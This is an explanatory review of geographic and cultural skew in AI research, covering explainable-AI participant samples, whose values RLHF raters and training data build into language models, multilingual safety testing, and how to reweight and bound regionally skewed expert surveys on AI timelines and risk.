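Reporting of participants' countries also varies with what a research community cares about. Among papers on usable security, Hasegawa and colleagues could identify the country in 76% of papers at human–computer interaction conferences, but only 56% at general security and privacy conferences. The security conferences publish more studies that use participants only to show that an attack works. The country can matter even in these studies, because some attacks depend on how well the target reads English.

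### Claims about "people" and "users"

Peters and Carman pointed out that a narrow sample is not a problem if a paper limits its conclusions accordingly, and that earlier audits had counted samples without checking the conclusions drawn from them. They therefore also read the 107 explainable-AI papers whose participants' country was known, looking for claims that went beyond the people studied. They found such claims in 75 papers (70%), typically that "users" or "humans" prefer one kind of explanation to another.

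The papers with sweeping conclusions did not have more varied samples than the others, although such conclusions need more varied evidence to support them. Of the 75 papers, 63 had only WEIRD participants, and 56 had participants from a single country or region.

The standard was strict, since one unqualified sentence was enough for a paper to count, even if the authors were more careful elsewhere. Someone who writes "users prefer shorter explanations" may well expect readers to understand that this means the users in the study. Still, Peters and Carman found little sign that the authors had thought about the issue. Of all 206 papers, 94% didn't mention that culture might affect how people respond to an explanation. Peters and Carman also examined 34 reviews of this literature, and 32 didn't comment on the narrow sampling.

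Culture may affect which kinds of explanation people prefer. In several psychology experiments, Americans tended to explain behavior by internal causes, such as a person's beliefs or character, while people in India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China put more weight on circumstances and social roles. Greed would be an internal explanation for a bank robbery, for example, and poverty a circumstantial one. Most explainable AI resembles the American style. Of the papers, 89% tested explanations that cite a system's internal workings, such as how confident it was or which features it weighed most.

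From this Peters and Carman infer that many people outside the West may find such explanations unsatisfying. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this, and none of the 206 papers compared how different groups respond to the two styles. It's a large step from how people explain a bank robbery to what they want from a loan-scoring program. Someone who blames poverty for the robbery may still want to know which numbers the program used. The review shows convincingly that researchers overgeneralize, but it doesn't show that the researchers' conclusions are wrong.

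### No audit of technical AI safety

Nobody appears to have published a similar count for technical AI safety, though two recent reviews come close. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examines how alignment papers handle replication and report uncertainty, but not where their participants live. It reports that none of the ten papers in one sample cited an independent replication of its main claim. Silva recorded the methods and the treatment of race in 2,182 safety papers, but not the participants' countries.

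Silva's figures suggest why such an audit is missing. Only 1.1% of the safety papers, or about 24 over six years, used studies with people, compared with 10.5% of the ethics papers. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements. The true number of human studies is probably higher, because Silva classified papers by their titles and abstracts, and authors may mention a small experiment with people only in the body of a paper. But an auditor who started with 2,182 safety papers could easily end up with a few dozen, and fewer after dropping those that don't report participants' countries.

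Safety and ethics researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues said the main obstacles to studying people were a lack of time, money and access to participants. Technical researchers tended to value such studies less than their colleagues did, although several of those interviewed criticized their field for reducing complicated harms to single scores.

The 84% from FAccT is therefore a finding about AI ethics and shouldn't be applied to AI safety as a whole. Safety studies with human participants may well be just as Western, since the figure is 81% for explainable AI, a more technical field than most of those in the table. But even a figure of 100% would describe only a small share of safety research, because most technical safety papers have no participants to count by country. People still affect the results of those papers as paid raters and as people who write the test questions.

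This could change soon. Bo and colleagues note a recent rise in large experiments on whether people become emotionally dependent on chatbots and how chatbot flattery affects them. Researchers can't answer those questions by testing a model alone, and the answers could plausibly differ between countries. If researchers reported where their participants live, a later audit would not have to discard most of the papers.

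## Checking whose judgments are built into AI training and safety tests

Language models tend to answer questions about values more like people in rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. The people who rate a model's answers during training may not fully explain this, because many of the best-documented raters were not Western, and raters have less control over a model's values than one might expect.

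### How ratings enter a model

A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. Developers then train it on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, they use the raters' comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would choose. They use its scores to train the language model further. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' choices.

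Ratings adjust habits that the model already has. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of this training. For two possible answers, A and B, it implies:

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(β × (reward for A − reward for B))

Here, β is how strongly training follows the reward. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job far from their aging parents, and the model's answer is initially "go" 95% of the time and "stay" 5% of the time. If the raters like "stay" enough to triple its odds from 5:95 to 15:95, the answer is still "go" 86% of the time.

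A rater's background matters most when the choice is a matter of opinion and the company's instructions leave it open, and much less when a written rule settles the case. A rater who finds blunt refusals rude may still have to mark one as correct if the rules call for it. The company also chooses many of the prompts and decides what to do when raters disagree.

### OpenAI's early raters

The best-known disclosure concerns InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It gave them detailed instructions on judging whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI first told them to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness, and revised the instructions as the project went on.

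OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes a voluntary survey of these contractors. Ten of the 19 who answered (52.6%) were Southeast Asian, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Depending on the backgrounds of the 21 who didn't answer, the true Southeast Asian share could be anywhere from 25% to 78%. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the share was 23.8%, and the raters were more likely to be White and American.

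The InstructGPT contractors applied standards that an American company had written, so hiring them gave their countries little say in what counts as a good answer. Their backgrounds may still have had some effect on their ratings, but nobody can check, because the demographic survey they answered was anonymous and can't be matched to the ratings.

### Datasets that vary the raters

Three public datasets include raters from several countries and record their backgrounds. The *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains raters' judgments of whether conversations with a chatbot were safe. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records people's conversations with 21 models and the scores they gave the answers. Community Alignment, the dataset released with *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), records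 which of four answers people thought was best.

| Dataset | Raters | Countries | Guidance on what to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, 990 conversations | 173 | United States and India | Fixed safety questions |
| DICES, 350 conversations | 123 | United States | Fixed safety questions |
| PRISM, 8,011 conversations | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | None |
| Community Alignment, 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Own preference |

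DICES raters answered questions such as whether the chatbot had spread misinformation or engaged with a controversial topic. Such fixed questions leave less room for personal taste, though an American and an Indian may disagree about which topics are controversial. The larger set could be used to compare the two countries' raters, but Aroyo and colleagues analyze only the set with all American raters, so their paper doesn't show how far the two countries differed.

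In PRISM, the ranking of the models depended on where the raters came from. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among people in Asia, and another rose seven places among people in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because the regional groups were not large, and the order of the top ten models also changed a lot when Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people from the whole sample. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that PRISM's British and American samples had 300 people each, which left 900 for the rest of the world. All participants spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample still skews White, Western and educated.

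Zhang and colleagues have stronger evidence on differences between people, because they also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among answers that expressed different values. The team placed people on two scales that researchers often use to compare societies. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from valuing physical and economic security ("survival") to valuing personal autonomy ("self-expression").

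In all five countries, people's scores centered on the middle of both scales, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four corners. The 21 models the team tested were far more alike. When they answered in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

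The models therefore fail to represent many Americans and many Indians. Recruiting raters from more countries would not fix this if the new raters were all secular graduates. "Western" is also a loose description of the bias, since many people in the West don't share it.

Some datasets for narrower tasks cover more countries. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on disagreement between raters, lists an offensive-language dataset with raters from 21 countries.

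### Which people the models resemble

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues, including Henrich, who co-invented the WEIRD label, asked which human populations GPT most resembled. They asked GPT questions from the World Values Survey 1,000 times each and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries and territories. For each country, they calculated the correlation between GPT's average answers and the country's across the survey. They then checked whether this correlation fell as a country's cultural distance from the United States rose.

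Similarity fell as cultural distance rose, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 countries that had a distance score. Cultural distance therefore accounts statistically for about half of the variation in similarity (r² = 0.49). In a separate analysis, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

The −0.70 correlation is not fully independent evidence, because the scale of cultural distance also draws on the World Values Survey. A model whose survey answers resemble Americans' will almost automatically look less like countries whose answers are far from America's. Two other results don't have this problem. GPT's similarity to a country also rose with the country's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index (a correlation of 0.85). And on a different test, which asks which two of three things belong together,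 GPT tended to pair "hair" with "beard" (the same category) rather than with "shampoo" (used together). Its pairings were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

Later studies mostly agree, although their methods differ. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* gave the survey to five older models and found that GPT-3.5's answers were closest to those of WEIRD countries and that those of BLOOM, a multilingual model, were the furthest away. The less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights charters, according to AI judges. Some of these models agreed, for instance, that a husband should always know where his wife is. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models told to answer as a "typical person" gave answers similar to those from Catholic European countries, and that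 their answers varied far less than people's do.

In the most recent test, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, as if from users in ten countries. Two AI judges scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers would predict. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but the advice for Japan was 0.43 points less individualist than predicted.

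Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes in the training text. A simpler explanation may be that the models give everyone much the same mildly individualist advice. Japan had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries, so such advice would look too collectivist there and too individualist in Nigeria. The size of the gaps is also doubtful. The study subtracts a rescaled survey answer, on divorce for example, from an AI judge's score for a piece of advice, and a score of 3 may not mean the same thing on both scales. The study is good evidence that newer models still fit some countries better than others, but weak evidence of how much better.

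### Do skewed raters make skewed models?

Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause of the skew is training text, because people in WEIRD societies write a disproportionate share of it. The other main candidates are the raters and the company's rules. Separating these causes takes experiments that change one at a time. Testing finished models isn't enough, because a single model can have American text, raters and rules all at once.

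Opinions in the training data can certainly move a model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and measured:

agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 ÷ answers matching either group

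If 70% of the training answers came from group 1, a model that copied the mixture would score 0.7. Models trained with each of the five methods overshot the proportion in their training data on the topics it covered. They also shifted in the same direction on questions they had not trained on, though by less. When the models reasoned before answering, the overshoot mostly disappeared, but the preference for group 1's answers remained. So a moderate skew among raters could, in principle, become larger in the model.

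This is close to a worst case, because every training example was a question that divided the two groups. Ordinary rating data rarely contains such a clear choice. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced models' values through training and found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, largely set them. Widely used sets of ratings then changed them very little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. Artificial data with a wider gap between the answers' values could override the earlier ones. People write some of the example answers, so their writers may matter more than the raters.

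Zhang and colleagues found the same obstacle. When a model produced four answers in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. A religious rater in Brazil would therefore often have no religious answer to choose. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Training on the more varied answers then moved models toward whichever values the team chose, while training on the usual answers barely moved them. Because an AI judge made the choices in this experiment, the problem came from the options rather than from who was choosing.

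Reward models usually begin as copies of a language model, and Christian and colleagues tested how that starting model influences them. They compared ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, having each one score every word in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same ratings, the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest and the one built on Gemma scored "Love" highest. The team found the same kind of difference in the original language models, and it persisted when they trained new reward models on identical data.

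This shows that models trained on the same ratings can end up with different values, but not that training text makes models Western, since both starting models came from American companies. Multilingual BLOOM's low WEIRD score fits that explanation better, but BLOOM also differs from GPT in its developer and later training, which could also explain the score.

The evidence on company policy is even weaker. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Claude's advice was individualist partly because Anthropic trains it on written principles that stress autonomy. But GPT-5.4 comes from a different company with its own rules, and its advice was just as individualist.

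To test directly how raters affect a model, researchers could recruit raters in two countries, such as the United States and Nigeria, and give both groups the same instructions and the same varied set of answers. They would then train one copy of the same model on each group's ratings. Repeating this with different instructions would show how much the company's rules matter. None of the studies above ran this kind of test. A skewed group of raters is therefore a good reason to check a model for skew, but it isn't proof that the model is skewed or that new raters would fix it.

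### Safety tests in English and in translation

Safety tests depend on human judgment too, because someone has to write the prompts and decide which answers are harmful. Most of this work is in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that even Chinese received about a tenth of the attention English did. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, much as many studies with human participants never name the country. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were only in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) says that earlier reviews treated African languages as part of a general "low-resource" category, which hides any differences between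 them.

Government bodies have begun to test how much this matters. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, Canada and elsewhere. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, tested two openly available models in ten languages, and had people check the answers.

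Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with results within about 10% to 15% of the English ones. In one of the five categories of harm, they were weaker in English. The choice of model mattered about as much as the language. On average, 85% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 74% of the other's. The institutes call these findings indicative because they ran most tests only once and had few people to check each language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small test of a single model, also found a gap between English and other languages, which it describes as smaller than the one researchers measured in 2023.

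Both tests relied largely on translated prompts, so they show whether a model applies the same rules in another language, but not whether those rules are right for the people who speak it. The institutes ran into this problem. Canada's team translated prompts into Cantonese for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

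Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't solve the problem. In the institutes' exercise, the AI judge disagreed with human raters by more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, so a shortage of data for small languages can't be the whole explanation. In a later joint exercise in July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, in English and eight other languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how they added a second AI judge and kept the human checks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later exercise.

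Writing prompts locally avoids some translation problems, but the local raters can still be a narrow group. For *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, researchers hired 50 students who together spoke seven of the region's languages. All 50 attended the same top university, which required them to pass an English test for admission.

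## Testing whether a regional skew changes a survey's result

An expert survey that heavily overrepresents Westerners can still give the right answer if experts elsewhere would have answered similarly. Sometimes this can be checked by comparing answers across regions. In the best-known surveys of AI researchers, people educated in Asia gave earlier forecasts than people educated elsewhere, although by 2023 the wording of the question mattered more than the region. A 2026 survey of AI safety and ethics researchers included only eight people who worked outside North America and Europe, too few for any statistical method to make them representative of the rest of the world.

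### How the test works

A hypothetical survey covers 100 researchers, 80 in region A and 20 in region B. In A, 60% agree with a claim, and in B 30% do, so 54% of the whole sample agrees. The result is meant to describe a benchmark population with half its members in each region.

Start by comparing the answers by region. With two regions, the error in the total is:

error = (A's share of the sample − A's share of the benchmark) × (A's answer − B's answer)

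In the example, the error is (80% − 50%) × (60% − 30%), or 9 percentage points. If either difference is zero, there is no error, so even a very lopsided regional mix doesn't change the result on questions where the regions agree.

The next step is to reweight the answers. Each respondent's weight is their region's share of the benchmark divided by its share of the sample, which is the inverse of the representation ratio. Respondents in A get a weight of 0.625 and those in B get 2.5. The total drops from 54% to 45%, so it is no longer a majority.

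Then see how much precision the weights cost:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

This gives 100² ÷ 156.25, or 64. The reweighted survey is only as precise as an ordinary survey of 64 people, because half of the result now depends on the 20 people in B. If a few of them give unusual answers, the result changes a lot.

Reweighting also assumes that those 20 people think like everybody else in B. That may be false if, for example, they all trained in A or only people with good English replied, and the weights would then amplify unrepresentative answers. The last step is therefore to work out what the total could be without that assumption. Anywhere from 0% to 100% of the people in B might agree, so the total could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Such ranges are usually much wider than anyone would guess, but a conclusion that holds across the whole range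 doesn't depend on a guess about B.

### A 44-year gap in 2016

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly asked authors at leading AI conferences when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which received responses from 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted. Together, the respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. Those educated in Asia gave it the same chance within 30 years, and those educated in North America within 74.

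"Educated" refers to where a respondent was an undergraduate. Grace and colleagues used this as a proxy for country of origin, since many of the Asian respondents had moved abroad to study or work. Someone with a first degree from Beijing and a job at Stanford counts as Asian here, while the Emerging Technology Observatory would credit that person's papers to the United States. An Indian who went to college in Boston counts as North American. The gap therefore relates to where people grew up and trained, so one can't use it to correct a count of where they work now.

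The team checked whether something other than region could explain the difference. With gender, citations, seniority and question wording held constant, respondents educated in North America still forecast waits about 2.9 times as long as those educated in Asia, and respondents educated in Europe forecast waits about 1.7 times as long. Neither citations nor seniority predicted the forecasts. The type of expert also seemed to matter much less than region. In a separate survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the median dates from AI experts and roboticists were 2061 and 2065, within a decade of the machine-learning researchers' 2057.

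The regional gap varied by question. The 2016 survey also asked when machines would be able to take over particular jobs. The table shows the predicted number of years until there is a 50% chance of this, by respondents' region of undergraduate study.

| | North America | Europe | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.6 | 13.2 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 20.2 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 41.0 | 46.4 | 31.4 |
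| AI researcher | 123.6 | 80.0 | 109.0 |
| All jobs | 168.6 | 130.8 | 104.2 |

Respondents from Asia and North America nearly agreed on when truck drivers would lose their jobs, while Europeans gave the earliest date for AI researchers. Some of this is probably noise, since only 97 people answered the question about all jobs, perhaps 25 or 30 from each region. Still, even within a single survey, a regional difference on one question is a poor guide to the difference on another.

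The regional gap barely distorted the headline figure of 45 years as a summary of what conference authors thought. The team looked up where a random sample of non-respondents had studied and found that 34% had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 31% of respondents. For North America, the shares were 22% and 25%. Correcting for this would move about 3% of the sample from North America to Asia, which would change the headline figure by about 3% of the 44-year gap between the two groups' forecasts, or a little over one year.

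The answer depends on the benchmark. If the population of interest had 20 percentage points more people educated in Asia and 20 points fewer educated in North America, the same arithmetic would move the forecast nearly nine years earlier. Both results are approximate because AI Impacts averages probability curves rather than dates. It fits a curve to each person's answers and takes the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

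### Wording mattered more than region in 2023

AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in the fall of 2023, with 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that the combined forecast now gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, only 24 years away. Respondents educated in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the other respondents as a group.

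The earlier 44-year gap and the later 11-year gap compare different regions. The first is between Asia and North America, which had the latest forecasts of any large region. The second is between Asia and all other regions, including Europe, whose forecasts had been less extreme in 2016. Forecasts had also become shorter overall, which leaves less room for people to differ by decades. The gap probably did shrink, but by an unknown amount. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so someone could probably compare the same regions in both surveys.

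Changing the wording of the question moved the forecast by 17 years. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half estimated how likely it was to exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. These are two ways of asking for the same probability curve, but the 50% date was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they average the two.

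In 2016, by contrast, people's answers differed more between regions than between question wordings. North America and Asia differed by a factor of 2.9, while wording changed answers by a factor of about 1.4.

Another wording effect is much larger than both. AI Impacts also asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every *task*, better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. In the 2023 survey, they were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The researchers can't fully explain the gap. The questions about occupations came after questions about specific jobs, and some respondents may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines.

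A sample with too few people from Asia makes the HLMI forecast somewhat too late if the aim is to describe researchers worldwide. Given the 11-year regional gap in forecasts, raising the Asian share by 20 points would bring the date forward by about two years. The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is a much larger concern.

### Are researchers educated in Asia more worried about extinction?

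In the 2023 survey, respondents educated in Asia gave a median probability of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, compared with 5% for those educated in North America and Europe. Western samples therefore appear to understate the worry by half.

Answers to another question in the same survey make it hard to say that researchers from Asia are gloomier in general. The question asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5% whether respondents were educated in Asia, North America or elsewhere. Those educated in Asia gave a higher median probability than the others to an extremely good outcome (15% against 10%).

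Medians of this kind can also jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their minds, because people tend to answer in round numbers. A change in wording alone produced the same jump. The median was 5% among respondents asked about extinction caused by "future AI advances", and 10% among those asked about extinction caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The second probability should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction.

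In each of Asia, Europe and North America, at least half of the respondents gave extinction a probability of 5% or more, so the same is true of any weighted mix of the three. This supports the weaker claim that the typical published AI researcher from these regions saw extinction as a real possibility, whichever benchmark is right. AI Impacts had too few respondents in Africa and South America to support even that claim there.

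### Who makes the forecasts now

The AI Impacts dates reflect what researchers thought in 2016 and 2023. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more current. The Forecasting Research Institute has run it since June 2025, putting new questions to the same people about once a month.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, while superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, expect it in 2047. Under the panel's definition, AGI must outperform a top-tenth professional in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

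LEAP's 2050 is close to the earlier survey's 2047, but that doesn't show that experts barely changed their minds. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows a much higher cost, so it should be easier to meet than HLMI. LEAP's date also applies only if AGI arrives this century. Combining it with the median probability that AGI does arrive this century gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, not 50%.

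LEAP's panel is at least as Western as one would expect. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) looked for experts "whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult". They invited highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, and 339 people completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of the 119 policy experts, 75 work at organizations that the paper names, mainly American and British ones such as Brookings, RAND and GovAI.

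The panel's results are weighted by region. In the first survey, 67% of the experts who responded lived in North America, and weighting reduced this to 62%. The weights are designed to match the institute's own list of invitees, which is 60% North American, 23% European, 14% Asian and 3% from everywhere else. Murphy and colleagues report that the weights don't substantially change any result. This is good evidence that the respondents resemble the invitees, but it doesn't show whether the invitees resemble the world's AI experts or the people likely to advise policymakers outside Washington and London.

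Reweighting the sample from 67% North American to 60% would reduce the effective sample size by only about 2%, because both groups are large. The team was more worried about a skew in outlook. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long been concerned with AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees. Halving that group's weight made no meaningful difference to the results, and this check is trustworthy because the group included close to a hundred people. By contrast, only about ten of the 339 respondents (3%) represented Africa, Latin America and Oceania.

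A differently chosen panel would also be forecasting a slightly different event, because the panelists are predicting when most of them will agree that AGI exists.

Answers to this style of question have already been misreported. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panelists had instead estimated the percentage of the panel that would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. A panelist who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. After criticism from readers, the Forecasting Research Institute revised the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

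A more representative panel wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that in 2026 the best AI model would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. Adding respondents from Lagos or Jakarta would have improved the forecast only if they had predicted faster progress.

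### A survey of safety and ethics researchers

The forecasting surveys cover AI researchers in general. The 2026 survey by Bo and colleagues is one of the few to ask AI safety and ethics researchers about their own field. It is about why researchers concerned with harm to humans rarely include people in their studies.

The team surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them. It recruited mainly from attendees of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and found others through social media and searches for authors of influential papers. Participation was unpaid. Of the 93, 32 worked mainly on technical research, 26 on sociotechnical research (psychology or human–computer interaction, for example), 25 on governance, and 10 on philosophy and ethical theory.

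Researchers in every discipline said that studies with human subjects would be more useful than their current practice suggests. They were also more interested in studies in real settings than in laboratory studies. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), the main obstacles were lack of time (average 2.6), lack of funding (2.3) and lack of participants (1.8). One interviewee could not run a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. Some junior researchers said their advisers steered them away from studies with human subjects.

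To see how the disciplines valued such studies, the team asked respondents about four risks: programmers losing their skills, languages dying out, biased decisions by courts or employers, and human extinction. Respondents rated several methods for each risk on a five-point scale. Some methods involved people, such as testing a feature with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark.

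For a serious risk that is already here, sociotechnical researchers rated the human methods 0.74 points higher than the others. Technical researchers also preferred them, but by 0.32 points less. The preference shrank by a further 0.38 points for less serious risks and 0.33 for more distant ones. Together, these differences imply that technical researchers would rate human methods 0.29 points below the alternatives for a risk that is both less serious and more distant, such as the loss of languages.

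The survey also has limitations unrelated to geography. Only seven respondents worked in industry, although companies do much of the most influential research. People who volunteer for a survey about human research probably like such research more than average. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the real divide between the disciplines is therefore probably wider than they measured.

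### Eight people for the rest of the world

Of the 93 respondents, 44 worked in North America and 41 in Europe. The other eight worked elsewhere, five of them in a single region. Among the interviewees, 11 were in North America, five in Europe and one in Asia. The team compared respondents by discipline but skipped the first step of the test, comparing them by region. It could hardly have done that step well with only eight respondents from outside North America and Europe.

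Suppose someone reweights the survey anyway, so that the eight count for 40% of the total. The 40% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true share of safety and ethics researchers who work outside North America and Europe. Each of the eight now carries 5% of the total weight, about seven times as much as a respondent in North America or Europe. When the weights add up to 1, the effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights:

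1 ÷ (8 × 0.05² + 85 × 0.00706²) ≈ 41

The survey loses more than half of its precision. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is about evenly divided, the margin of error grows from about 10 percentage points to about 15. These margins are valid only for a random sample, which the 93 respondents were not.

The effective sample size of 41, if anything, overstates the precision of the total, because most of the uncertainty comes from the eight respondents outside North America and Europe. If one of them changes their answer, the total moves by 5 points. If researchers outside those two regions were evenly split on a question, a random eight of them would still divide 6 to 2, or more lopsidedly, 29% of the time. Even if all eight gave the same answer, the true share of those researchers who agree with it could be as low as 63%.

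A larger problem is that the eight respondents are probably not a random sample. They came to the survey through an international conference, the team's social media or a search for influential papers, all of which favor people already connected to the field. Some may have trained in the West. Weighting can make their answers count for more, but it can't add the opinions of researchers the survey never reached. Estimating a share for the rest of the world to within 10 percentage points would take a random sample of about 96 people there, which is more than the entire survey.

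This leaves the bounds. Suppose 70% of the respondents in North America and Europe agree with some claim. They make up 60% of the reweighted total, so they contribute 42 points. Researchers elsewhere could add anything from 0 to 40 points:

lowest possible total = 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 0% = 42%

highest possible total = 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 100% = 82%

A comfortable majority in the sample could thus be a minority of the field. If the benchmark were the world's population, roughly 85% of which lives outside North America and Europe, the effective sample would be about 11 people and the total could be anywhere from 11% to 96%, a range so wide that we could learn almost nothing from the survey.

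### Which claims survive

A regional skew of any size doesn't invalidate a claim that something exists. For example, the interviewee in Asia, who worked at a non-profit, was one of three who said that organizations like theirs often have no ethics board to approve research on people. This shows the obstacle comes up in Asia, but not whether it is more common there than in Europe.

Very large majorities also remain majorities however people in the missing regions would have answered. If those regions are given a weight of 40%, a majority in the sample is certain to be a majority overall only if it is above 83%, because 60% of 83% is about 50%. Few survey results are that one-sided. In Bo and colleagues' sample, 77 of the 93 respondents (83%) identified with more than one research area, which is almost exactly at that threshold.

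A regional skew also has fairly little effect on trends, if the skew is the same in each survey. Between 2022 and 2023, the AI Impacts date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. A shortage of respondents from one region would affect both dates, and the effects would largely cancel out unless opinion in that region had changed very differently. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences than the 2022 one, but authors from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the other respondents.

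Percentages closer to 50% need a breakdown by region. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 people how much priority society should give AI safety research, and 70% wanted it to have more. If 30% of them were educated in Asia, as in 2016, that would be around 400 people, easily enough to see whether they agreed with the rest. The paper doesn't report this comparison, although the result bears more directly on the field's agenda than any date for HLMI.

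When a survey has too few respondents for a regional breakdown, one can still calculate how different the missing regions would have to be to overturn a result, and ask whether there is any reason to think they differ that much. For example, Bo and colleagues found that lack of time outranked lack of funding as an obstacle by 0.3 points. With the rest of the world again weighted at 40%, this would reverse if researchers there rated funding as the bigger obstacle by more than 0.45 points. The survey also found that technical researchers' preference for human methods was 0.32 points weaker than that of sociotechnical researchers. With the same weighting, this would reverse if technical researchers' preference in the rest of the world were more than 0.48 points stronger than that of their sociotechnical colleagues.

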